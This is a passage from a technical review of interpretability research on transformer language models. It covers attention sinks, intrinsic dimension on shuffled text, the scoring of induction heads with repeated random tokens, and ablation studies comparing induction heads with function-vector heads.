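4. All positions therefore leave the first layer with identical vectors, and the argument repeats for each later layer.

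The first token normally stands out because it has a few extremely large activations. Here every other position has them too, so attention no longer concentrates on one position.

The attention weights themselves can still differ, because the rotation depends on the distance between two positions. If the score that a head computes for a pair always lies between −ξ and ξ, the weight that position t gives to any single token is at most

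e^{2ξ} / (e^{2ξ} + t − 1).

This bound falls to zero as t grows, but it can be very loose for short inputs. With ξ = 5 and t = 64, it is 0.997, which rules out almost nothing. The proof shows that the first token loses its special activations at any length, but it rules out a sink only for long inputs, and the zeros in the table were measured rather than derived from the proof.

GPT2-XL keeps its attention sink on repeated tokens because it adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so identical tokens start out different. The sink in this model follows the position vector, not the token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position vector with one from a later position, the sink metric on repeated tokens fell from 62% to between 0.2% and 11%. When they swapped the first and fifth position vectors, the metric fell to 1.4% for the first token and rose to 58% for the fifth.

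### Why a random token can serve as the sink

Almost any token can produce a massive activation when it comes first in the prompt, meaning that a few entries of its vector become far larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies vectors that point that way.

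Before the next attention layer, the model rescales each vector to a standard length. Because a few entries in the first token's vector are huge, rescaling shrinks the other entries to nearly zero, so very different first tokens end up with nearly the same vector and nearly the same key. Heads whose queries align with this key give the first token most of their attention.

Sun and colleagues tested each vocabulary entry in the first position. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of entries produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose input vectors had barely changed from their initial values. A uniform draw is more likely than text to put one of these exceptions first, but the probability is only 0.2% for Llama 3 8B and 1.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. If researchers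 leave out the special start token, as some do in induction tests, an ordinary token from the random draw becomes the sink.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3.2-1B five sequences of five tokens each, drawn at random from the vocabulary with no start token. They found that entry 894 of the 2,048 in the vector entering the second layer's feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. In one of the random sequences, this entry was 8.807 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other four. Its average for the first token of ten natural sentences was 8.81.

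The close match in massive activations at the first token is weaker evidence about random sequences than it seems, because that token can attend only to itself. Its activations don't depend on whether the rest of the sequence is a sentence or nonsense, so the comparison is only between single tokens.

Mao and colleagues bypassed tokens and fed random vectors directly into the feed-forward block. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into entry 894, but not when they moved it into entry 0 or 1,742. This result makes it unlikely that some other feature of real first tokens causes the massive activations.

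The attention the first token receives depends on later tokens, because they supply the queries and the competing keys. Random tokens change both. This may be why Mistral-7B loses some of its sinks even though a random first token can act as one. None of these studies tested that explanation.

Studies also disagree about how closely attention sinks and massive activations are linked. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which make the first token's vector nearly the same for every input. Evidence from pretrained models partly supports this. When Mao and colleagues set entry 894 of the first token's vector to −7.5 or lower, massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46.

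Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation and found that attention sinks can form without massive activations. In one version, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the sink metric rose from 46% to 61%. Massive activations appear to be the usual way sinks form in standard models, but not the only possible way. A random-token result about massive activations therefore does not establish the same result about sinks, or vice versa.

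### The dimension of a cloud of activations

The last group of measurements describes how activation vectors are arranged overall. These vectors may have 4,096 entries, but they vary in far fewer independent directions. Intrinsic dimension estimates the number of these directions from the distances between neighbouring points.

In a space of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^d. The distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour should therefore be about 2^{1/d} times the distance to the k-th. This ratio is about 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.02 in 40. The GRIDE estimator computes the ratio for every point and finds the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. It assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. The estimate can depend on k, so researchers look for a range of k over which it is stable.

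Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. On real text, the intrinsic dimension rose to a clear peak in the middle layers. On their corpus-wide shuffles, which are close to frequency-matched random sequences, it stayed low in all layers. The peak grew during training, and it roughly marks the layer after which simple classifiers begin to recover syntactic and semantic information from the activations. Cheng and colleagues take the high dimension as a sign that the model is extracting abstract linguistic content.

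Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect. They took 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens from a broad text collection, cut each into blocks and shuffled the blocks. The intrinsic dimension again peaked in early to middle layers, but the peak was higher for smaller blocks, and in their main example it was highest when they shuffled individual tokens.

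Both studies used GRIDE, but on different point clouds. The choice of models cannot explain their disagreement, because all four models in the later study (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B) were also in the earlier one.

| | Cloud across sequences | Cloud within a passage |
|---|---|---|
| One point | The vector at the last token of one sequence | The vector at one token of the passage |
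| Number of points | 10,000 sequences | 1,024 tokens |
| What was shuffled | A whole corpus, in written words | One passage, in the model's own tokens |
| Rough dimension on real text | 40 | 10 |
| Effect of shuffling on the peak | Lower | Higher |

A cloud of last-token vectors, one from each sequence, reflects how many ways the sequences can differ. The last token's vector can combine information from the whole sequence, so on real text the points differ in topic, grammar, tone and much else. A shuffled sequence has no sentence to summarise, so its last vector may mostly reflect the last token and the words that happened to precede it. This leaves fewer directions in which the points can vary.

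The cloud of token vectors from a single passage reflects how its tokens differ from each other. In a coherent passage about taxes, the tokens share a subject and context, which keeps their vectors closer together. Shuffling breaks the connections between neighbouring words, so the vectors spread out in more directions.

Viswanathan and colleagues similarly explain that last tokens from unrelated prompts have little meaning in common, which raises the dimension of the cloud they form. This explains why the dimension is higher across sequences than within a passage, but not why shuffling lowers it. To explain that, we also need Cheng and colleagues' interpretation that the model builds a rich summary only when there is something to summarise.

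The two explanations fit together well, but the studies differ in other ways that could matter. One used sequences of 20 words and the other used passages of 1,024 tokens. Length is probably not the main cause, because Cheng and colleagues got very similar results for two of their models with 128-token sequences. The units they shuffled may matter more, because shuffling a model's own tokens also breaks up words. Some of the increase within passages could come from that instead of lost meaning. Computing both kinds of cloud from the same shuffled inputs would settle this.

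Random text can therefore have a lower- or higher-dimensional representation, depending on whether the points are different sequences or different tokens of one sequence.

### Does dimension follow loss?

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that passages with a higher loss tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension. The correlation was positive in all four models and appeared in early layers, well before the model computes its predictions. If the correlation also held for random tokens, their very high loss would imply a very high intrinsic dimension within a sequence.

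The proposed explanation links the dimension of the last layer's vectors to average loss in three steps. First, the logits are a linear function of these vectors, so the cloud of logits and the cloud of vectors should have similar dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithms of the two dimensions correlate at 0.98. Second, a cloud of logits with more dimensions tends to produce predictions with higher entropy, with a correlation of 0.6. Third, average entropy is close to average loss, because on ordinary text a model is about as uncertain as it should be.

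The second step has some theoretical support. If the probabilities of D possible tokens are spread evenly over all the combinations that add up to one, their expected entropy in nats is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1,

which grows like the logarithm of D. It is 1.9 nats for D = 10 and 3.3 for D = 40. Real logits need not be distributed like this, so the formula illustrates the link without proving it.

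The third step fails on uniform random tokens. For a prediction p, the expected loss is ln V + KL(U‖p), as derived earlier, while the entropy of p is ln V − KL(p‖U). The loss is at least ln V and the entropy is at most ln V, so they are equal only if p is uniform. In the earlier example of a model that puts 90% of its probability on one token, the expected loss is 13.1 nats and the entropy is 1.4 nats.

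If dimension rises and falls with entropy, as the explanation suggests, a model that makes confident wrong predictions on random tokens could have a very high loss and a low dimension. The correlation comes from ordinary passages, where loss and entropy are nearly equal, so it cannot establish whether dimension would follow loss or entropy on inputs where the two differ.

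## Finding induction heads with repeated random tokens

Researchers also use random tokens to locate individual attention heads, most often induction heads. These heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if token B followed token A earlier, they make B more likely when A appears again. Some work defines an induction head by the circuit, or set of connected components, that produces this pattern. Most studies of large models instead use a behavioural test with repeated random sequences.

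### The two-head circuit

An attention head cannot complete the pattern alone. At the second A, it would have to attend to B because B came after the first A. But a head scores each earlier position using only the vector at that position and the vector at the current position. Before any attention layer has run, the vector at B contains no information about A.

Olsson and colleagues describe how two heads in different layers solve this problem:

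1. When the model processes B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to A. It adds information about A to the vector at B.
2. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the vector there, which represents A.
3. The induction head compares this query with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B now contains information about A, so the two match and B receives a large attention weight. The identity of B hardly affects the match.
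4. The head's value and output matrices carry the identity of B to the current position and raise B's logit.

The circuit matches on A and copies B, so it can work for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing the architecture so that each key included part of the key from the previous position. The key at B then contained information about A without needing an earlier head. Transformers with at least two layers normally show an abrupt improvement in their use of context early in training, and one-layer models do not. A one-layer model with the modified keys also showed this improvement.

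GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour in another way, because it adds position vectors to its token vectors. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies that first A's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query, so it attends to B. A behavioural test cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because in both the induction head ends up attending to B.

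Real induction heads also do more than these steps describe. In a comment published with the article, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports an experiment on two-layer models without multilayer perceptrons. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss this preserved. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back preserved 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches preserved only about 65%. Adding two-token matches, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], preserved another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

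### A definition based on behaviour

It is much harder to read a circuit from the weights of a model that has multilayer perceptrons, as nearly all language models do. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by two properties on a repeated random sequence:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

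Heads show both properties to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear group that shows them far more than expected by chance.

The random tokens exclude heads that copy any plausible continuation. For example, if a text mentions "a patient" and later has the word "the", such a head could copy "patient" next, even though "patient" has not followed "the" before.

Olsson and colleagues test the two properties separately, averaging each test's results over ten examples. For each test, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones.

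For prefix matching, the input is a start-of-sequence token followed by four copies of the same 25 random tokens. A head's score is its average attention weight from each token to the positions just after that token's earlier occurrences.

In the copying test, the 25 tokens appear only once. The test calculates how the head's output would change the logits if it skipped the later layers. It subtracts the average change and sets negative values to zero, so that only increases count. The score compares the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. It measures whether a head generally copies what it attends to, but not whether it copies the right token during a repetition.

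Olsson and colleagues compared both scores with measures computed directly from the weights and found good agreement in their small models without multilayer perceptrons. This supports the behavioural tests, but only for models whose circuits researchers can also read from the weights.

### The induction score and its chance level

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a simpler test that measures attention alone. They draw 50 tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, r_1 to r_50, and add a copy, r′_1 to r′_50. If A(r′_i → r_{i+1}) is the weight that a head gives to r_{i+1} when the model processes r′_i, its induction score is

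S = (1/50) Σ_{i=1}^{50} A(r′_i → r_{i+1}),

averaged over 1,000 random sequences. For the last term, r_51 is r′_1, because the first token of the copy comes directly after r_50. With the three-token sequence *plaster, Norwegian, glass* and its copy, the score would count the weight from the second *plaster* to the first *Norwegian*, from the second *Norwegian* to the first *glass*, and from the second *glass* to the second *plaster*.

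To find the chance level, suppose a head spreads its attention evenly. At the i-th token of the copy it can attend to 50 + i positions, including the current one, so each gets a weight of 1/(50 + i). This falls from 0.0196 at the start of the copy to 0.01 at the end. The expected score is the mean,

(1/50) Σ_{i=1}^{50} 1/(50 + i) ≈ 0.0138.

For other lengths, the chance level is close to (ln 2)/n, where n is the number of tokens before the copy, so it is about 0.007 for 100 tokens.

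A head that always gave all its attention to the correct token would score 1, about 73 times chance. One that gave the correct token half its attention would score 0.5, or 36 times chance. Evenly spread attention cannot produce scores this high, but a score of 0.03 is only about twice chance.

The score depends on both how accurately a head finds the right position and how much of its attention it uses to do so. A head that gives 80% of its attention to an attention sink and 20% to the correct token scores 0.2, less than half the score of the head above, even though it never attends to a wrong continuation.

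A head could also get a perfect score of 1 by always attending 49 tokens back, whatever the tokens are. The copy starts exactly 50 tokens after the original, so this is always the correct position. Such a head is unlikely in a trained model, and a researcher could rule it out by varying the length of the sequence.

Yin and Steinhardt select the top 2% of heads in each model, with no minimum score. This is about three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and about 20 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. Selecting heads by rank always produces some heads, even in a one-layer transformer, which cannot contain the two-head circuit. Researchers who use this method should therefore also report the heads' scores, so that readers can compare them with chance.

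### Checking heads first found on sentences

*Interpretability in the Wild* is a useful check on the random-token test because it first found its heads using English sentences. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and "5.5" means head 5 in layer 5, counting both from zero. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The study replaced activations with those from sentences containing other names to identify 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task.

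Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend mostly to the previous token and supply information to the keys of 5.5 and 6.9. The study then gave the model 100 tokens chosen uniformly at random, followed by a copy of them, and measured these and other heads again.

| Heads | Role on the sentences | Result on repeated random tokens |
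|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 6.9 | Induction | Both among the five highest induction scores and the 20 largest contributions to the next-token prediction |
| 2.2 and 4.11 | Attend to the previous token | The two highest previous-token scores |
| 0.1 and 3.0 | Attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token | Both among the three highest scores for this |
| 0.10 | The same, but less precisely | Does not stand out |
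| Most name movers | Copy a name into the prediction | Raise the logit of the correct next token |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Lower the logit of the correct next token |

The agreement for the first four heads is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two of the 144 heads picked at random would both be in the top five about one time in 1,000, and would be the top two about one time in 10,000.

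Name-mover heads also did well on random tokens, but only on the output measure. They raised the logit of the correct next token, which does not establish that they had high induction scores. Measuring output alone would group them with heads 5.5 and 6.9.

The test missed head 0.10. On web text, this head attends mainly to the current token, but if that token is a name that appeared earlier, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. Random sequences contain few names, so they rarely trigger this behavior.

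A head's success on random tokens also does not establish what it contributes to a sentence. On random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 help predict the next token in the repetition. In the example sentence, that token would be "went", which followed the first "John". But in that sentence, the output of these heads indicates that "John" is a repeated name and where it first appeared. Later heads use this information to reduce the attention that name movers give to "John".

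The study also looked for the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, in which an earlier head supplies a position to the induction head's query. It found no significant effect through the queries, so heads 5.5 and 6.9 seem to use the previous-token mechanism in these sentences, which their high induction scores could not have shown.

### Details that change the result

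Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that match prefixes on real data get anomalously low scores on test sequences without a start-of-sequence token. They included this token in their prefix-matching test but mistakenly omitted it from their copying test. They do not explain the low scores, but attention sinks may be involved, because without a start token an ordinary random token has to serve as the sink. Yin and Steinhardt define their test sequence without a start token, so their test could give similar heads scores that are too low.

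Studies also differ in how they describe the position an induction head should attend to. In [A][B] … [A], that position is B, the token after the first A. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition to say that the head attends to tokens "followed by" the current token. Read literally, this means the token before the first A, but their next sentence makes clear that they mean B.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, give the usual definition of prefix matching but then describe their calculation as the attention weight on the current token's earlier occurrence. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, also describe prefix matching as attention to that earlier occurrence, the first A.

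These may be slips in wording rather than errors in the calculations. But a test that measured attention to the first A would give higher scores to duplicate-detecting heads, such as 0.1 and 3.0 in GPT-2 small, than to induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, so it is safer to check the formula or the code as well as the description.

The number of copies affects the score's scale. In Olsson and colleagues' four-pass test, a token in the fourth pass has three correct positions to attend to, and a perfect head may divide its attention among them. If the score is the average of the individual attention weights to correct positions, as their appendix seems to describe, it cannot exceed 0.5. If it adds up each token's weights before averaging, the maximum is 1, so a cut-off chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.

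#### Heads that lower the copied token

In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes strongly but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Olsson and colleagues do not count these as induction heads, but the induction score cannot exclude them because it measures only attention.

Doan and colleagues argue that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads. They cite pruning experiments which suggest that nearly all heads can copy to some extent, so a copying score would not separate induction heads from the rest. This is a reason not to search for induction heads by copying alone, but it does not justify ignoring the direction of a head's effect once prefix matching has identified it.

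Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening in the model. Their input is a string of distinct random tokens that contains the pair [A][B] once and ends with a second A. They run the model on this clean input and on a corrupted one with a random token in place of B. Then they run the corrupted input again, replacing one head's activations with those from the clean run. If ℓ is the logit of B at the end of the sequence, the head's importance is

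I = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupted) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupted).

A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means this head alone restored the full logit of B. A head that attended to B but lowered its logit would get a negative value.

A low value on this test also does not mean that a head is unnecessary for induction. The previous-token head in the circuit carries information about A to the position after A. That information is the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so restoring it should change nothing.

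#### Token frequency

It is unclear how much token frequency affects the induction score. Doan and colleagues exclude the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary to avoid frequency effects, but they do not measure whether including those tokens changes the result.

Excluding these groups could have only a fairly small effect on a uniform sample. They would make up 8% of the tokens, and about 15% of adjacent pairs would contain at least one of them. If each pair's attention score depended only on its two tokens, excluding the groups could change a head's average score by at most about 0.15. That would not make a strong head look weak, but it could change the order of heads with similar scores.

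Some indirect evidence suggests that a token's frequency affects how well models repeat it. Wang and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models to repeat a token a given number of times, from 2 to 512. The models tended to repeat common tokens endlessly and often stopped too soon with rare ones. But the experiment measured response length, not attention, so it cannot show whether prefix matching, copying or something else caused the difference.

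A direct test would compare the same heads on separate sets of common, intermediate and rare tokens. Each token should appear only once per pass. Otherwise common tokens would recur more often, which could lower a head's score even if it handled them as well as rare ones.

### Sequences that require more context

In a plain repeated sequence, a head that matches one token and a head that matches several usually attend to the same place. In [A][B][C] … [A][B], for example, a head at the second B attends to C whether it matches B alone or A and B together. A researcher can only distinguish the two kinds of head with a sequence in which B has more than one successor.

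Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built such sequences from random tokens. A simplified version uses three tokens in three orders:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, b, a

If these blocks appear repeatedly in random order, the token after c can be a or b, depending on the block, so the model also has to use the tokens before c. The experiment uses eight tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, arranged in four different orders to make four blocks. Each block occurs eight times, for a total of 256 tokens.

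A harder version uses four tokens in four orders to form small blocks as before, then adds another level by arranging those blocks into four larger blocks. Each larger block occurs eight times, giving 512 tokens in total. The model has to recognise which larger block it is in to predict the first token of the next small block.

Saanum and colleagues first selected induction heads in the usual way, by comparing each head's attention on a random sequence repeated twice with the ideal pattern. They then measured how these heads behaved on the structured sequences. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the heads selected this way included two types. Adaptive heads, in later layers, learned over the course of the input to attend to successors from the right kind of block, while static heads, in earlier layers, continued to attend to successors from all kinds of block.

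The test also missed some heads that learned to attend to the correct successors on the structured sequences. A head with a low induction score may therefore still help continue more complicated patterns.

The selected heads were still important as a group. When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the selected heads to zero, the two smaller models predicted the structured sequences no better than chance, and the largest became much less accurate. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This shows that the selected heads matter for repetitive random-token patterns, which resemble the selection test much more than ordinary language does.

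#### How the adaptive heads get their information

To find out how a model recognises the right block, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict whether the current block was of the same kind as the one before it. For several heads, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on the simpler sequences.

One of these heads, the fourth in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B (counting from zero), always attends to the previous token. It looks like the first head in the induction circuit, but its output contains information about more than one earlier token, because an earlier layer may have already moved information from the token before into the vector it reads. A chain of heads that each attend one position back can therefore carry information over longer distances.

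Saanum and colleagues disabled this head and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still gave most of its attention to tokens that had previously followed the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block. Finding matches and choosing between them can therefore depend on different information. A plain repeated sequence tests only whether the head finds the match, because each token has just one possible successor.

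The same difference between heads appeared on 32 English prompts. One prompt mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then gives a clue to which city comes next. Across the set, adaptive heads attended more to the correct continuation, while static heads showed no such preference.

#### Which repetition a head attends to

Induction heads can differ within a single layer too. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared heads in layer 15. One head attended mostly to the most recent repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also attended to all the repetitions, but included the tokens around each correct position.

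Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, which made it useless for predicting what came next. The third and fourth heads almost stopped attending to it. The input was a real phrase, so learned associations between its words could have influenced the heads. Repeating the experiment with random tokens would remove that possibility.

These preferences affect how heads score on different versions of the standard test. When the sequence is repeated only once, each repeated token has one earlier occurrence, so a head that prefers the earliest occurrence and one that prefers the latest can both score 1. If the sequence appears four times and the score counts only the most recent earlier occurrence, the head that prefers the latest would still score 1. The other head would attend to the counted position only in the second pass, so it would score about 0.33.

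## Testing those heads on natural-language tasks

The LessWrong critique described earlier suggests that some heads copy only as a fallback, when random input doesn't trigger their usual behavior. If so, a high induction score identifies heads that use context but doesn't show what they use it for in ordinary text.

The test may also miss heads. In a comment under the post, its author describes an experiment on GPT-2 small, unpublished at the time, that measured how much each head relies on distant context. The experimenters replaced the distant part of one head's input with text from an unrelated passage and recorded how much the model's loss rose. Some heads with low induction scores depended on distant context by this measure. The author did not know what these heads do. The comment includes no figures, so it is evidence that such heads exist but not that they are common.

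### Copying heads that also translate

Olsson and colleagues had already found heads that copy random tokens and do something more abstract on natural-language text. When a sentence appears in English, then in French and German, one such head in a model with 13 billion parameters attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. Its attention moves out of sequence where the languages order their words differently.

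Another head handles lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon before each number, this head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same kind. If it had spread its attention evenly over the numbers in all four kinds of line, about 25% would have gone there.

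These differences were not apparent from the size of the heads' prefix-matching scores. The score was 0.75 for a head that mostly repeats text word for word, 0.85 for the translating head, and 0.94 for the head that sorts lines into kinds.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that exact copying may be a special case of a more general operation, which finds something similar to the current token earlier in the text and continues in the same way. Tokens in a random sequence are rarely related in meaning, so the operation would reduce to exact matching. If they are right, the random-token test detects the same operation that the heads use on natural text, in its simplest form. If the fallback hypothesis is right, what a head does on natural text may have little to do with copying. Studying a few hand-picked heads cannot show which explanation is correct, so later studies disabled whole groups of high-scoring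 heads to see which tasks the models did worse on.

### Disabling heads chosen on random tokens

Most of these experiments use few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples of a task followed by a new case. In-context learning is a model's ability to solve the new case from the examples, without any change to its weights.

In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested two models this way in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on 50 random tokens repeated four times, then disabled the top 1% or 3% (1% is about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads). They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other text, so the head no longer responds to the prompt. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

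In the main tasks, the model labels strings as "Foo" or "Bar". In three of them, "Foo" strings contain a pattern of letters, such as X H X H (repetition), V D D D (recursion) or X B V B X (centre-embedding), and "Bar" strings are random letters. In two others, the label depends on the categories of two words. For example, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", while a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

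| Task | Full model | Top 1% disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, set 1 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, set 2 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 67.2% | 97.7% |

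Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing on the repetition task. Disabling ten random heads never lowered accuracy by more than 5.8 points on these tasks. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

These are large effects, but the letter tasks resemble the test that selected the heads. The string X H X H is an instance of [A][B] … [A] → [B], so a head that matches prefixes responds to the property the model has to classify. The word pairs contain no such repetition, and with ten examples the top ten heads made a difference of only 3.2 and 4.5 points. With five examples, the difference rose to 11.0 and 12.5 points, and disabling 3% of heads greatly reduced performance on every task. High-scoring heads therefore contribute to the word-pair tasks too, but with ten examples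 the model performs nearly as well without the top ten.

The attention patterns on word pairs fit the more general kind of matching. When Llama-3-8B processes the last piece of "grape", its highest-scoring head attends to the words that followed other fruits earlier in the input. Crosbie and Shutova then blocked this kind of attention in the selected heads without disabling them completely. On the letter tasks, they blocked only attention to labels, line breaks and colons. Blocking it in the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered performance on the repetition task by 26.0 points, close to the 31.6-point drop when the heads were disabled.

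Most of the heads' contribution therefore depends on attending to these positions. But a head could attend to the labels either to copy one of them or to identify the task, and blocking attention prevents both.

The effect also appeared on ordinary classification tasks, but less consistently. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. In Llama-3-8B, disabling the highest-scoring 1% of heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% when the task was to decide whether a sentence is subjective, while disabling random heads reduced it by 11.8%. When the task was to judge whether a film review is positive, the improvement fell by 113%, so the examples slightly reduced accuracy. On a hate-speech task, disabling the high-scoring heads had no more effect than disabling random ones.

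Doan and colleagues later found the opposite effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, where disabling three of the highest-scoring heads improved performance on the letter-pattern tasks. They disabled fewer heads than Crosbie and Shutova did and set the attention weights to zero instead of substituting an average output. Both results can be correct, but they show that the effect of disabling induction heads depends on how many a researcher disables and how, even on tasks that suit these heads.

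### Heads that represent the task

Many few-shot tasks require more than copying. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the answer is "slow", which does not appear in it. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give antonyms, then produce the antonym of "fast".

A function vector is an internal activation that represents such a task. Inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no examples of them, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) explains. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs supply this information. Yin and Steinhardt find them using a method from earlier work:

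1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task t correctly, and average the head's output. Call the average ā_t.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt above might become "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:". It no longer demonstrates antonyms.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt p̃, replace the head's output with ā_t, and measure how much the model's output for the correct answer y increases.

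If f(·)[y] is the model's output for y, the head's function-vector score is

S_FV = f(p̃ | head output = ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y],

averaged over prompts and tasks. A head scores highly if its average output carries enough information about the task to make up for misleading examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested the top 2% of these heads together. They added up the heads' average outputs for a task and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the model. On prompts with shuffled answers, this restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

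Unlike the induction score, the function-vector score measures the effect of a head's output and uses meaningful tasks. A random sequence demonstrates no task, so a function-vector head has no task to represent.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* divides function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers", which have a negative direct effect on the output. In each setting, the study shuffled the information at the positions the strongest canceller attends to, while keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52% to 83% of the negative effect. Any measure based on attention weights alone would therefore miss most of what such a head does.

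### Separating overlapping groups

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each kind as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the effect of disabling heads on 19 others, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

The two scores are correlated, which makes the groups harder to compare. The largest overlap in any model was about 15%, which would be three of the top 20 heads in a model with 1,024 heads. Seven models had no overlap.

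Some of those zeros mean little because four of the 12 models have 144 heads or fewer, so their top 2% contains at most three heads. In those models, a single shared head would have produced an overlap of at least a third.

Although the two sets of heads overlap little at the very top, function-vector heads still have high induction scores, at about the 90th to 95th percentile in most models. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head in this range has about 51 to 102 heads above it. Disabling the top 20 heads by induction score would miss it, but disabling the top 10% would probably include it. Yin and Steinhardt disabled up to 20% of heads. At that level, disabling "induction heads" would also disable many function-vector heads, and researchers could attribute the effect of those heads to copying.

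They solved this with a control called exclusion. When disabling heads in order of induction score, they skipped the top 2% of heads by function-vector score, and vice versa.

Without exclusion, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads, but less than disabling function-vector heads. With exclusion, disabling induction heads had an effect comparable to disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still had a large effect, even with the top induction heads left intact. In the smallest model, however, the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

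The comparison between the two kinds of head somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts and then tested them on more few-shot prompts. The tasks differed but the format was the same, so we would expect the function-vector score to predict the results better than the induction score, which is measured on random tokens. Comparing induction heads with random heads avoids this problem and is more informative here. It suggests that, once we set aside the strongest function-vector heads, a high induction score is a poor predictor of a head's importance for few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

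#### Why earlier results looked different

Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to in-context learning, but they measured something else by it. Their measure was how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt calculate it as

L_50 − L_500,

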